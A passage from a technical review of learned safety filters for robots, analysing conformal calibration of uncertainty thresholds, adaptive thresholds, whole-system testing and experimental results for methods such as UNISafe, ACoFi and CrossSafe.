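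Setting α_trans to zero would give a stronger guarantee, with no false alarms in 90% of familiar runs. Each run's score would then be its largest uncertainty. Seo and colleagues found that this made the threshold too high, because the ensemble's estimates are noisy. For example, if noise raises one step to 0.9 while the other 299 stay below 0.2, the run's score is 0.9, even though its 90th percentile is still below 0.2. A threshold near 0.9 would let through many unfamiliar transitions.

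### What thirty runs can support

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but the robot uses only the one they did collect. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the true coverage, which here is the share of all familiar runs that meet the limit once θ is fixed. An unlucky set of 30 runs could contain mostly smooth, easy pulls, and θ would then be too low for ordinary use.

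The chance of this has an exact formula. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof, which first replaces each run's score with the share of all familiar runs that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. The threshold becomes the 28th smallest of 30 shares, and its value equals the coverage. The k-th smallest of N uniform random numbers follows a Beta(k, N + 1 − k) distribution, so the coverage for Jenga follows Beta(28, 3).

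This distribution has a mean of 90.3% and a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Of all possible sets of 30 runs, 41% give a coverage below 90%, 15% give less than 85%, and 4% give less than 80%. The simulated tasks of Seo and colleagues had more calibration runs and a stricter α_cal, and their coverage varies much less:

| Task | Calibration runs | α_cal | Rank of the threshold | Mean coverage | Coverage that 95% of calibration sets exceed |
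|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 500 | 0.05 | 476th | 95.0% | 93% |
| Simulated block-pulling | 100 | 0.05 | 96th | 95.0% | 91% |
| Jenga | 30 | 0.10 | 28th | 90.3% | 80% |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the reference distribution as α(1 − α)/(N + 2). Halving the standard deviation therefore requires about four times as many runs, or about 120 instead of 30 for Jenga.

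A team that cannot collect more runs could use the largest of the 30 scores as its threshold. Coverage would then fall below 90% only if all 30 runs came from the lowest-scoring 90% of runs, which has a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The higher threshold would make false alarms rarer but let more unfamiliar transitions pass.

### False alarms, not missed hazards

The discussion so far concerns runs like the recorded ones. Seo and colleagues state that their guarantee applies only to in-distribution data and bounds the rate of false alarms. A useful alarm must also go off when the robot does something dangerous that isn't in the recordings, which the guarantee does not cover.

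The coverage guarantee can hold even when the uncertainty estimate is useless. Suppose the estimate is zero for every latent state and action. Each of the 30 calibration runs then scores zero, so the 28th smallest score is zero and θ = 0. Every step of every new run also scores zero, which does not exceed θ, so coverage is 100%, above the required 90%. But because no transition can exceed the threshold, the OOD failure set is empty, and a car steering into the purple rectangle triggers no alarm.

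A score made of random numbers is almost as bad. It would flag roughly the same share of steps on a practised pull as on a shove that topples the tower, and it would still meet the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates warn more generally that coverage holds for any score, but the usefulness of the result depends on how well the score ranks the model's errors. In UNISafe, conformal prediction only sets the threshold, so all the power to detect unseen hazards comes from the ensemble's disagreement.

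Seo and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a transition above the threshold can be "reliably classified as OOD" because such scores are rare on familiar data. That conclusion also requires knowing how common unfamiliar transitions are. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transitions are unfamiliar and all 10 exceed the threshold, but so do 5% of the 990 familiar ones. Then about 50 of the 60 transitions classified as OOD are familiar, so about five in six classifications are wrong.

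In the earlier test, where the simulated car had to stay within a strip, the filter with the calibrated threshold passed 4.9% of unsafe states as safe and wrongly rejected 6.9% of safe ones. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3, the filter passed 56% of unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, the filter passed 3.3% of unsafe states but rejected 15% of safe ones. This is good evidence that calibration can find a sensible threshold, and that a threshold that is too high can be much more harmful than one that is too low. But the recordings in this test covered the whole safe region, which the theorem does not require and which is not true of the Jenga data.

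Bounding the missed hazards would require a calibration set of hazards. In the rice-pouring task described earlier, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had recorded spills, so they could choose a threshold that let through about 12% of them. That threshold works for spills like the recorded ones, but there are no examples from which to calculate one for failures that nobody has seen.

### The filter changes its own data

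Even the bound on false alarms depends on new runs resembling the calibration runs, and a safety filter tends to break that condition. The calibration runs were recorded without the filter. When the filter is on, it replaces some of the robot's actions, so the arm visits different states.

For example, suppose recorded runs spend 2% of their steps near the edge of the familiar region. If 40% of the steps there exceed the threshold and 1% of steps elsewhere do, about 1.8% of all recorded steps exceed it. If the task policy keeps pushing the robot towards the edge while the filter keeps holding it back, the robot might spend 30% of its time there. About 13% of steps would then trigger an alarm, although neither the threshold nor the world model has changed.

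The same threshold also determines which imagined transitions count as failures during training. These transitions come from the world model's predictions and the actions of a half-trained fallback policy, and neither has to resemble a recorded run. Mao and colleagues, who use conformal methods to calibrate a predicted chance of staying safe, face a related problem because the states a model predicts are distributed differently from those it encodes from real images.

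Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) show in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* how closely the threshold depends on the data. To correct a learned safety value V that might be too optimistic, they picked one state from each of many simulated runs, ran the fallback policy from that state, and computed the safety value V* that the policy actually achieved. They used the amount by which V exceeded V* as the score and applied conformal prediction to these scores to get a correction q̂. The filter switches to the fallback policy when V − q̂ is zero or less.

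The calibration runs, however, used a filter that switched when V itself reached zero. The corrected filter switches earlier and therefore visits different states from those used to calibrate q̂. Recalibrating would change the correction, and the states would change again. Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that this may violate exchangeability.

Their guarantee for q̂ also applies to one state at a time. If each step independently had a 1% chance that the corrected value was still too high, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of containing at least one such error.

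A mismatch between old and new data can sometimes be corrected by giving more weight to the calibration points that resemble the new ones. According to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), this requires knowing, or estimating very accurately, how much more common each input has become, and it requires the relation between inputs and outcomes to stay the same. Neither condition is easy to establish for latent states with 1,536 numbers.

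### Moving the threshold during use

The 2021 paper, by Gibbs and Candès, instead corrects the threshold as errors appear. Their method, adaptive conformal inference, suits predictions whose accuracy soon becomes known, such as tomorrow's temperature. It keeps a working error rate αₜ and updates it after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, λ is a step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. A lower αₜ makes the next range wider. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers αₜ by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so αₜ stays level when one prediction in five is wrong.

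Adding up the updates over T steps gives

average error rate − α = (α₁ − α_T₊₁) / (λT).

The working rate cannot drift far below zero, because the predicted range then becomes infinite and no error can occur. The right-hand side therefore shrinks as T grows, even if the data change, so the method does not need exchangeability. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is weaker, because it holds only on average over the whole stream of data.

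Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this idea to a safety filter and call the result ACoFi. Its critic gives every action a predicted safety value Q(y, a), where y is the latent state. One step later, the filter has a new observation and computes what the prediction should have been:

R = (1 − γ) ℓ(y) + γ min{ℓ(y), V(y′)},

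with y′ for the next latent state. This is the discounted safety equation again. If Q was higher than R, the difference is a measure of overconfidence, and otherwise the score is zero. ACoFi takes the (1 − αₜ)-quantile q of all past scores and adds it to the switching threshold. The task policy keeps control only if

Q(y, a) > q + γε + (1 − γ) ℓ(y),

where ε is the lowest safety value that the designer accepts.

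With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and a current margin of 1, the last two terms come to 0.118. If the critic predicts 0.5 for the task policy's action and q is 0.3, the threshold is 0.418, so the action goes ahead. After a few overconfident predictions, q may rise to 0.4. The threshold is then 0.518, and the same action triggers the fallback policy. If errors persist, q becomes infinite and the fallback policy takes over regardless of the prediction.

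### What ACoFi's theorem leaves open

Huriot and colleagues prove that, in the long run, task actions lead to a learned safety value below ε in at most a share α of all steps. How long the run must be depends on an extra term in the bound for finite times, which is

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ) / (λT).

With α₁ = α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and 100 steps, the extra term is 0.85/5 = 0.17, almost as large as the target of 0.2. The theorem therefore allows an error rate of up to 37% over the first 100 steps. After 1,000 steps, the extra term falls to 0.017.

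That term limits deviations in both directions, but only too many errors are a problem. The sum of the updates gives a tighter limit on excess errors. With these settings, αₜ never falls below −0.04, so the excess error rate over 100 steps is at most (0.2 + 0.04)/5 ≈ 0.05. A filter that starts with a more permissive α₁ of 0.8 loses this advantage, because its excess could reach nearly 0.17.

An average can also hide a cluster of errors. Eighty correct predictions in a row raise αₜ from 0.2 to 1. It then takes 25 errors to bring αₜ back to zero, and they could all occur in a row. If a car drives down an empty road and then meets an obstacle, the correct predictions on the empty road will already have relaxed the filter.

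The share α refers to all steps, including those the fallback policy controls. Huriot and colleagues conclude that at least 1 − α of the task policy's own steps respect the limit, but this does not follow. If the task policy acts in only half of all steps, errors in 20% of all steps could mean errors in 40% of its own steps.

Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" because it only bounds the long-run rate of errors. The theorem also concerns the learned safety value and not real failures, which is a more fundamental limit. ACoFi compares the critic's prediction with a number computed from the margin function and the same critic one step later. If the margin function and the critic are wrong in a consistent way, the comparison doesn't detect it. For example, if both rate every state at 1, then Q = 1 and R = (1 − γ) + γ = 1 at every step, so the score is always zero and the filter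 never records an error, however often the car crashes. An uncertainty score that is always zero exploits the same loophole. The theorem does not certify the fallback policy either; ACoFi only decides when to prefer it.

The method is still useful when errors appear in the learned values. Huriot and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. The car had trained at constant speed with exact steering. In three of the four tests, random disturbances changed its speed, its steering or both. The comparison filter used the fixed threshold ε = 0.1, and each filter had 16 runs of about 600 steps. A violation is a step on which the learned safety value was too low.

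| Conditions | Violations per run, no filter | Violations per run, fixed threshold | Violations per run, ACoFi | Fallback steps per run, fixed threshold | Fallback steps per run, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

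ACoFi had fewer violations under all four conditions, and every car reached its goals. But it also switched to the fallback policy more often, so some of the improvement may come from extra caution rather than adaptation. A fixed filter with a higher threshold would have been a useful comparison.

A harder simulated task gives clearer support for adaptation. A car had to get past fixed and movable obstacles using camera images, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. With a target of 0.2, ACoFi had 36 violations per run, compared with 140 for the fixed filter, and used the fallback policy slightly less (424 steps against 435). With a target of 0.1, it had 20 violations. Both filters made the car much less useful, cutting the goals it reached per run from 5.9 to about one.

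Little of this follows from the theorem. In the first task, the 20% target would permit about 120 violations in 600 steps, and even the car without a filter had fewer than 20. In the harder task, the fixed filter also met the target, with violations on 14% of steps. The experiments are evidence that a moving threshold helps, but most of these tests would have met the target without one. The violations counted are low values on the learned scale rather than collisions with obstacles, so the experiments do not show how many crashes ACoFi prevented.

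### Testing the whole system

UNISafe's guarantee covers one component, the alarm for unfamiliar transitions. A Jenga run can also fail because the classifier fails to detect a falling tower, the safety value is wrong, or the fallback policy makes a poor move. If each of these three errors, and a missed hazard by the alarm, occurred in 5% of runs, up to 20% of runs could fail. Seo and colleagues describe their result as a component-level assurance and leave assurance of the whole system to future work.

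One can also test the finished system as a whole and count its failures, without analyzing the components. If the system fails in a share p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p = 3/n. After n runs without a failure, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The limit is about 6% after 50 runs without a failure, 1% after 300, and 0.1% after 3,000.

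In the second stage of their method, Tabbara and colleagues fix the switching filter, run it from newly drawn starting states, and record the lowest true margin in each run. Because these runs come from the filter that will be used, the earlier shift in the data no longer matters. With k failures in N runs, the Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution gives the lower limit on the share of safe runs. When k is zero, the distribution's 5% point is about 1 − 3/N. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

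This stage also justifies a design that the first stage could not. In one version, Tabbara and colleagues train several safety value functions, correct each one separately, and let the task policy continue as long as at least one rates its next state as safe. If each of five functions is too optimistic 10% of the time, the most favourable rating could be too optimistic up to 50% of the time. This stage measures the combined filter's failure rate on fresh runs, so it counts failures from any cause.

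In the Skittles test by Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, each filter prevented every spill in 60 runs. By the rule of three, this supports a spill rate below about 5%, but only when the bag starts in one of the three positions they tested.

Test runs count only if nobody has used them to tune the filter. If a run fails and the team repairs the filter, the count starts again from zero. The starting states must have the same mix as in later use. The result is an average over that mix, so a 1% limit on failures could hold even for a filter that always fails from one starting position, as long as fewer than 1% of runs start there.

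The time and danger of testing limit this approach more than the mathematics does. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but 3,000 runs with a real Jenga tower would take 100 hours at two minutes each. If a robot works beside people, each failed test could injure someone. However, the rule doesn't require trust in the world model, the ensemble or the critic, and it measures what the user cares about.

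### Errors on the cautious side

Testing measures the errors of a finished filter. Training can also push errors in the harmless direction, so that the filter rejects some safe states but does not accept unsafe ones. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, do this for a robot that has to avoid obstacles. They replace the safety equation with two inequalities. In discrete steps, a function W has to satisfy

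- W(s) ≤ ℓ(s) in every state, and
- W(s) ≤ max over a of W(F(s, a)) wherever W(s) is zero or more.

Mathematicians call such a function a subsolution. Suppose W is positive in the current state. The second inequality ensures that some action leads to a state where W is at least as high, and the same holds from there on. W therefore stays positive, and so does the margin, because it is never below W. This means that every state where W is positive is safe.

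The four-state tower shows how much freedom this leaves. If W is 2.5 at the upright tower and −1 at the other three states, both inequalities hold, since the upright tower can stay as it is. This W misses one safe state, the leaning tower. But no subsolution can mark the tipping tower as safe, because its only successor is the fallen tower, where every subsolution is at most −1.

A network that marked every state as unsafe would also satisfy the inequalities, so Jang and Xiao train theirs to mark as many states as possible as safe. The network satisfies the first inequality by design because, as in Derajić's design, it subtracts a non-negative amount from a smoothed version of the margin. Training penalises the network wherever the second inequality fails. Jang and Xiao also search during training for obstacle arrangements that break the second inequality and add the worst ones to the training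 data.

Standard training fits the equation itself and penalizes errors in both directions equally. For avoidance problems of this kind, Jang and Xiao prove that a continuous function without infinitely steep slopes that satisfies the equation almost everywhere can only equal or exceed the true safety value, so any remaining error is optimistic. In their comparison, a network trained on the equation alone missed 0.7% of the safe states and led to collisions in 0.14% of simulated runs. The cautious network missed 0.9% of the safe states and led to no collisions.

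They tested the method on a simulated car in twelve kinds of scenes with round or rectangular obstacles. In nine of them, where at most six obstacles were within the car's reach at a time, the network marked 97% to 99.9% of the safe states as safe. It marked no unsafe states as safe, to within the accuracy of the grid solution, and the car had no collisions. Six other methods that learn one network or set of values for many scenes each produced collisions, and their worst collision rates ranged from 0.6% to 14.6%.

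In the three more crowded kinds of scenes, the method merges neighbouring obstacles into larger discs, and the share of safe states it recognised fell to between 86% and 94%. In one cluttered scene, it marked 784 unsafe grid points as safe. All of them lay near merged discs larger than any in training, and a check on the range of the inputs would have flagged them all. Two collisions also occurred in 48,000 runs that started from truly safe states. The states were labelled correctly in those cases, but the control policy failed.

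On a simulated drone with ten state variables, the method had collision rates between 0.004% and 0.16%, lower than the two comparison methods. In dense scenes, however, it recognised only 79% of the states known to be safe.

These results are for a horizon of one second, so "safe" means the robot can avoid a collision for that long. Jang and Xiao claim no formal guarantee for the trained network. The theorem requires a function that satisfies both inequalities everywhere, but training only makes violations of the second one rare.

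The method also needs the exact dynamics as a formula and the position and size of every obstacle, neither of which is available for the Jenga arm. One could train a subsolution inside a world model, but the proof would then apply only to the predicted dynamics. In the five-state example from the previous section, the world model wrongly predicts that shoving the tipping tower sideways leads to a twisted tower, which then stands upright again. Under that prediction, values of 0.5 for the tipping tower, 2 for the twisted one and 2.5 for the upright one satisfy both inequalities, so the cautious method would mark the tipping tower as safe, just as LatentSafe does.

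## How much do these methods reduce failures in experiments?

UNISafe's formal guarantee limits only false alarms, so evidence that it prevents failures has to come from experiments. Seo and colleagues compared it with LatentSafe, which has no uncertainty term, on a simulated car, a simulated arm that pulls a block out of a stack, and the real arm that plays Jenga.

### A car that has never seen a failure

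The car is the only one of the three for which the researchers could compute the true unsafe set on a grid and check the learned values against it.

The researchers began with the strip test described earlier, in which no recorded run contained a failure. They trained a filter for each of six uncertainty scores, used the same held-out runs to set every threshold, and let the resulting policies drive from random starts.

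| Uncertainty score | Unsafe states passed as safe | Safe states rejected | Balanced accuracy | Drives that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 4.9% | 6.9% | 0.941 | 96.7% |
| Variance of the members' means | 2.8% | 11.2% | 0.930 | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the world model | 2.4% | 15.4% | 0.911 | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted variance | 11.9% | 21.5% | 0.834 | 79.0% |
| Density of state and action | 12.3% | 1.9% | 0.929 | 76.9% |
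| Density of state alone | 43.8% | 0.7% | 0.778 | 64.0% |

Seo and colleagues call the second score "total uncertainty", but it is the variance of the ensemble members' mean predictions, and these networks do not estimate noise.

The table strongly supports scoring the action along with the state, and not using predicted noise as a sign of unfamiliarity. It gives little evidence about which ensemble score is best, because the top three are within 0.03 of each other. The researchers also point out that the simulated car involves little randomness, so separating noise from unfamiliarity could not help much.

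Balanced accuracy can also hide dangerous errors, because it counts classifying an unsafe state as safe the same as the reverse. The density of state and action classifies states almost exactly as well as the variance of the means by this measure, but the car stayed safe in 77% of drives with the density and 94% with the variance. More of the density's mistakes were unsafe states classified as safe.

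A poorly chosen threshold can reduce accuracy more than a poorly chosen score. Raising the threshold by 0.3, as described earlier, reduced the Jensen-Rényi filter's balanced accuracy to 0.712, lower than that of any score in the table.

### Hard starts and easy starts

In the second car test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The recordings consisted of 1,000 expert runs that never entered the unsafe set and 50 random runs, some of which did. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe classified 5% as safe.

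The researchers then let each fallback policy drive from states where the car could still avoid the obstacle. In 181 hard starts, where the car was heading for the obstacle, UNISafe's policy kept it safe 82% of the time and LatentSafe's 63%. Across all of the roughly 10,000 safe starts, however, the rates were 97% for UNISafe and 98% for LatentSafe.

These results imply that UNISafe failed more than LatentSafe on the easier starts. Over all starts, LatentSafe failed about 200 times and UNISafe about 300. On the hard starts, LatentSafe failed about 67 times and UNISafe about 33. That leaves about 130 failures for LatentSafe and 270 for UNISafe on the easier starts, and rounding in the published percentages cannot reverse the order. The uncertainty term made the safety values much more accurate and reduced failures on the hard starts, but it did not make the fallback policy safer overall.

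The test may still understate UNISafe's advantage as a filter. The fallback policy was in control from the first step, whereas in real use it takes over only after the filter detects danger. LatentSafe's optimistic values would delay that detection.

In this test, the researchers switched off UNISafe's uncertainty penalty outside the square arena, a form of help that was not possible with the Jenga arm. The results are therefore for a filter that relied on the researchers to specify which unfamiliar region was safe.

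### When more recordings make the uncertainty term unnecessary

Seo and colleagues repeated the obstacle test with different numbers of random runs added to the 1,000 expert runs. This time, they trained the failure classifier on the car's true state.

| Random runs | Recorded states that are failures | Classifier accuracy | Balanced accuracy, LatentSafe | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
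| 0 | 0.0% | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.1% | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 1.9% | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 6.7% | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With no recorded failures, LatentSafe does no better than guessing, while UNISafe scores 0.84. Adding ten random runs raises UNISafe's score to 0.93. With 500 random runs, the two methods score the same, so the uncertainty term makes up for missing data and stops helping once the data cover the dangerous region. Collecting 500 random runs is easy with a simulated car but often infeasible with a real robot.

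LatentSafe's accuracy drops from 0.84 to 0.75 when the number of random runs rises from 50 to 100. More data should not make a filter worse, so some of the drop is probably due to chance in training, perhaps through the classifier, which also got slightly worse. If chance can shift a result this much, differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between uncertainty scores do not mean much.

### Pulling a block from a stack

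In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The task policy was trained with a reward that penalized dropping a block, but it still failed in 41% of episodes. Seo and colleagues recorded 3,000 runs of this policy, trained the filters on them, and tested each filter from 1,000 random starts. They trained one more filter on 1,500 successful runs only.

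| Filter | Success | Failure | Incompletion | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| Trained on successes only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe, variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |
| UNISafe, density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |
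| UNISafe, Jensen-Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The failure rate fell from 30% with LatentSafe to 20% with UNISafe, a far larger drop than chance in the choice of 1,000 starts would explain. Frequent intervention alone isn't enough to reduce failures, since COMBO overrode more than half of all steps and prevented none.

UNISafe failed in 20% of episodes with the Jensen-Rényi score and 18% with the variance of the means, a gap that could be chance. The two versions differ more clearly in how many episodes succeeded or were left incomplete. Compared with no filter, the Jensen-Rényi version had 21 fewer failures per 100 episodes, 14 more successes and 7 more incomplete episodes. The version with the variance of the means had 23 fewer failures, but also 4 fewer successes and 27 more incomplete episodes.

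Which version is better depends on how bad a failure is compared with an incompletion. Per 100 episodes, the Jensen-Rényi version has 20 failures and 8 incompletions, while the other has 18 failures and 28 incompletions. The second is therefore better if a failure is more than 10 times as bad as an incompletion. If the robot is handling a wooden block, an hour of stalled episodes is probably worse than a few falls, which favors the Jensen-Rényi version. The other version would be better for a glass of acid, if the two-point difference in failure rate is real.

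The filter trained only on successes had a 71% success rate and a 28% failure rate, compared with 72% and 20% for UNISafe. Adding recorded failures and using a more complicated filter lowered the failure rate here but barely raised the success rate.

### Other task policies and harder blocks

That near-tie holds only for the policy that produced the training data. Seo and colleagues also tested a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe runs, and the policy with the uncertainty penalty described earlier, which they trained with LOMPO. They also made a hard version of the task in which the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. The table gives the failure rate, with the success rate in brackets.

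| Task policy | No filter | Successes only | LatentSafe | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, normal | 41% (58%) | 28% (71%) | 30% (68%) | 20% (72%) |
| Original, hard | 52% (48%) | 46% (47%) | 49% (51%) | 22% (64%) |
| Diffusion, normal | 44% (52%) | 38% (50%) | 51% (42%) | 15% (57%) |
| Diffusion, hard | 58% (17%) | 53% (29%) | 62% (18%) | 31% (38%) |
| LOMPO, normal | 63% (36%) | – | – | 26% (41%) |
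| LOMPO, hard | 95% (5%) | – | – | 36% (41%) |

UNISafe reduced failures by 47% to 66% and raised the success rate in all six cases. With the original policy on the hard blocks, it succeeded in 64% of episodes, compared with 47% for the filter trained on successes.

The diffusion policy failed more often with LatentSafe than without a filter, on both the normal and the hard blocks. A plausible reason is that the diffusion policy moves the arm in ways that the recordings of the original policy do not cover, and that LatentSafe's fallback policy acts on values that are too optimistic for such movements. This result is better evidence for the uncertainty term than the original comparison, because a filter meant to work with any task policy will regularly encounter unfamiliar movements.

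Even with UNISafe, 15% to 36% of episodes ended with a dropped block. The share of unfinished episodes also rose to 28% for the diffusion policy on normal blocks and 33% for LOMPO, so a good part of the added safety came from not finishing the task.

### Fifty replayed collapses

For the Jenga test, Seo and colleagues trained both filters on the 720 recorded runs, including the 90 failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had ended in a collapsed tower on the robot, with each filter able to override its actions. The tower fell in 4 of the 50 replays (8%) with UNISafe and in 41 (82%) with LatentSafe. UNISafe overrode 19% of the steps and LatentSafe 8%.

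LatentSafe's safety values were so inflated that the researchers raised its switching threshold to 0.2, compared with 0.05 for UNISafe. A higher threshold makes a filter more cautious, so the adjustment favoured LatentSafe. An even higher threshold might have prevented more collapses, but the researchers report LatentSafe's results only at 0.2.

Fifty replays are enough to show a clear gap between the methods, but too few to estimate UNISafe's failure rate precisely. Its four failures are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 19%.

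Failures are also easier for a filter to prevent in a replay than with a live controller, because the recorded actions do not respond to what happens. If the filter moves the gripper a few centimetres away from the tower, the remaining actions may never touch it. A person or a learned policy would go back and try again, so the filter would have to prevent the same failure several times. This may be one reason why UNISafe prevented over 90% of the collapses in the replays but only about half of the failures in the block simulation.

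Every replayed sequence had led to a collapse, so the test does not measure how often UNISafe interrupts a good pull. A filter that froze the arm at the first step would have a 0% collapse rate. Seo and colleagues also let a person steer the arm and say UNISafe allowed careful tilting and corrected erratic movements, but they give no counts for those sessions. They also don't say whether the 50 collapses were among the 90 failures used for training. If they were, the replays tested UNISafe only on new attempts at failures it had trained on.

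### A robot hand that drops fewer objects

The largest hardware test of 2026 used a filter with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object to a requested position and orientation with its fingers. Failure meant dropping the object, which counted as dropped once it was more than 0.3 m from the hand.

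Their filter does not switch to a fallback policy. It adds a correction δ to every command of the task policy, and in training it earns

1 / (1 + w‖δ‖² / 16)

per time step until the object falls, where w sets the price of a correction. With w = 0.5, leaving the command alone earns 1, and shifting all 16 joint commands by half of their maximum earns 0.89. A drop ends the episode and all further earnings, so the filter learns to correct as little as it can while keeping hold of the object. All of this training took place in simulation.

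The real hand then attempted 4,800 goals in 13.3 hours, with a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck, and with the wrist turned in six directions. Each row covers 1,200 goals.

| How the hand tracks the object | Filter | Drops | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion capture | no | 16 | 95.2% |
| Motion capture | yes | 4 | 91.5% |
| Depth camera on the wrist | no | 88 | 71.8% |
| Depth camera on the wrist | yes | 46 | 66.7% |

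With the camera, the wineglass accounted for 40 of the 46 remaining drops. For the other three objects, the filter reduced drops from 37 to 6. Chuang and colleagues found that the camera-based estimates of the wineglass's position sometimes had large errors that the simulation had not reproduced, and a filter does not become more cautious if it cannot detect that its input is unreliable.

They also compared their filter in simulation with filters based on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, using the rubber duck. A filter with the same switching rule as LatentSafe barely reduced the drop rate, from 9.1% to 8.2% of goals, and cut the goals reached from 92% to 79%. The correcting filter reduced drops to 4.5% and still reached 91% of goals. The researchers observe that objects often slip from a grasp that looks stable after a barely visible change in finger motion. A switching filter has to predict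 that moment, which small constant corrections do not require. UNISafe also uses a switching rule, so it could also struggle with failures that develop in a fraction of a second.

Results outside the training conditions were mixed. When the arm swung the hand around while the hand rotated an object, the object stayed in the hand in 38 of 40 trials with the filter and 32 of 40 without it. When the task was to pick up a toy duck and stand it upright, the robot succeeded in 3 of 10 trials with the filter and 7 of 10 without it. Ten trials are too few to be sure of that difference, but two similar tasks also had slightly fewer successes with the filter.

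### One filter for several robots

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trained a single safety value function and fallback policy for several two-armed robots and tested the resulting filter on robots it had never controlled. The filter receives the position and speed of every arm segment, so it can work with arms of different lengths and numbers of joints. The tests used five simulated robots and five tasks, such as stacking bowls. A drink carton stood in the robot's way, and the task policy planned its movements as if the carton were not there.

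Without a filter, the robots hit the carton in 64.1% of episodes. With it, the rate fell to 39.8% on the robots used in training and to 49.8% on a robot left out of training. Task success also fell, from 32.2% without the filter to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on a left-out robot. The filter's effect varied widely between robots. Collisions fell from 66.4% to 44.4% on one left-out robot but rose from 51.6% to 56.0% on another.

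This filter does not estimate its uncertainty either. On average, it took control in 13.2% of steps on familiar robots but only 9.2% on unfamiliar ones, where it also prevented fewer collisions. The figures vary a lot between robots, but the pattern would fit a filter that underestimates danger on unfamiliar robots. An uncertainty check might have made it intervene more on the new robots, though perhaps so often that they could no longer do their tasks. Tabbara and colleagues leave tests on real robots to future work.

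### Filters that do use uncertainty

Two other hardware studies from 2026 take uncertainty into account. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trains a robot arm to insert a USB plug by trial and error. Its method resembles Recovery RL, but the recovery policy also takes over when the critic has too little evidence for its prediction.

The critic is a single network that outputs n, the expected noise in its risk estimate, and ν, which acts like a count of supporting observations. The epistemic uncertainty is n/ν. If n is 0.5, the uncertainty is 0.05 when ν is 10 and 1 when ν is 0.5. This takes one pass through the network, so it is faster than an ensemble. But unlike the Jensen-Rényi divergence, this uncertainty rises with the noise even when the amount of evidence stays the same.

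Shithil and Liu report 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than recovery-based methods. The uncertainty estimate affects only when the recovery policy takes over. The recovery policy learns from human demonstrations to reduce the predicted risk. Unlike UNISafe, the filter does not check whether the recovery action is familiar.

Seo and Bajcsy, who also worked on UNISafe, ran the other study. Their method, described earlier, has an imaginary opponent choose the worst plausible outcome of each action. On a real robot arm, this lowered a safety filter's failure rate from 44% to 13%. It also raised the success rate of a related method, which picks the best of several proposed actions, from 35% to 70%. These gains come from preparing for chance outcomes, which UNISafe ignores, so missing data were not the only important source of failures.

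### Who chose the unseen failures?

UNISafe's experiments measure the effect of the uncertainty term well, because they compare UNISafe with LatentSafe, which is nearly the same method without that term. In these experiments, the term prevents many failures when the recordings contain few dangerous situations or the task policy moves in unfamiliar ways. The experiments provide less evidence about failures that nobody anticipated.

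In the strip test, the researchers chose a failure region that began where the recordings ended, so everything unfamiliar was also dangerous. The obstacle test included a harmless unfamiliar region, where they switched the penalty off by hand. Neither test required the filter to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar places from harmless ones on its own.

The recordings in the block test came from a policy that failed about 40% of the time. The results do not separate kinds of failure that appeared in the recordings from kinds that did not. Some of UNISafe's advantage may therefore come from handling known failures better, since its uncertainty term also removes falsely imagined rescues, such as the jump out of the purple rectangle.

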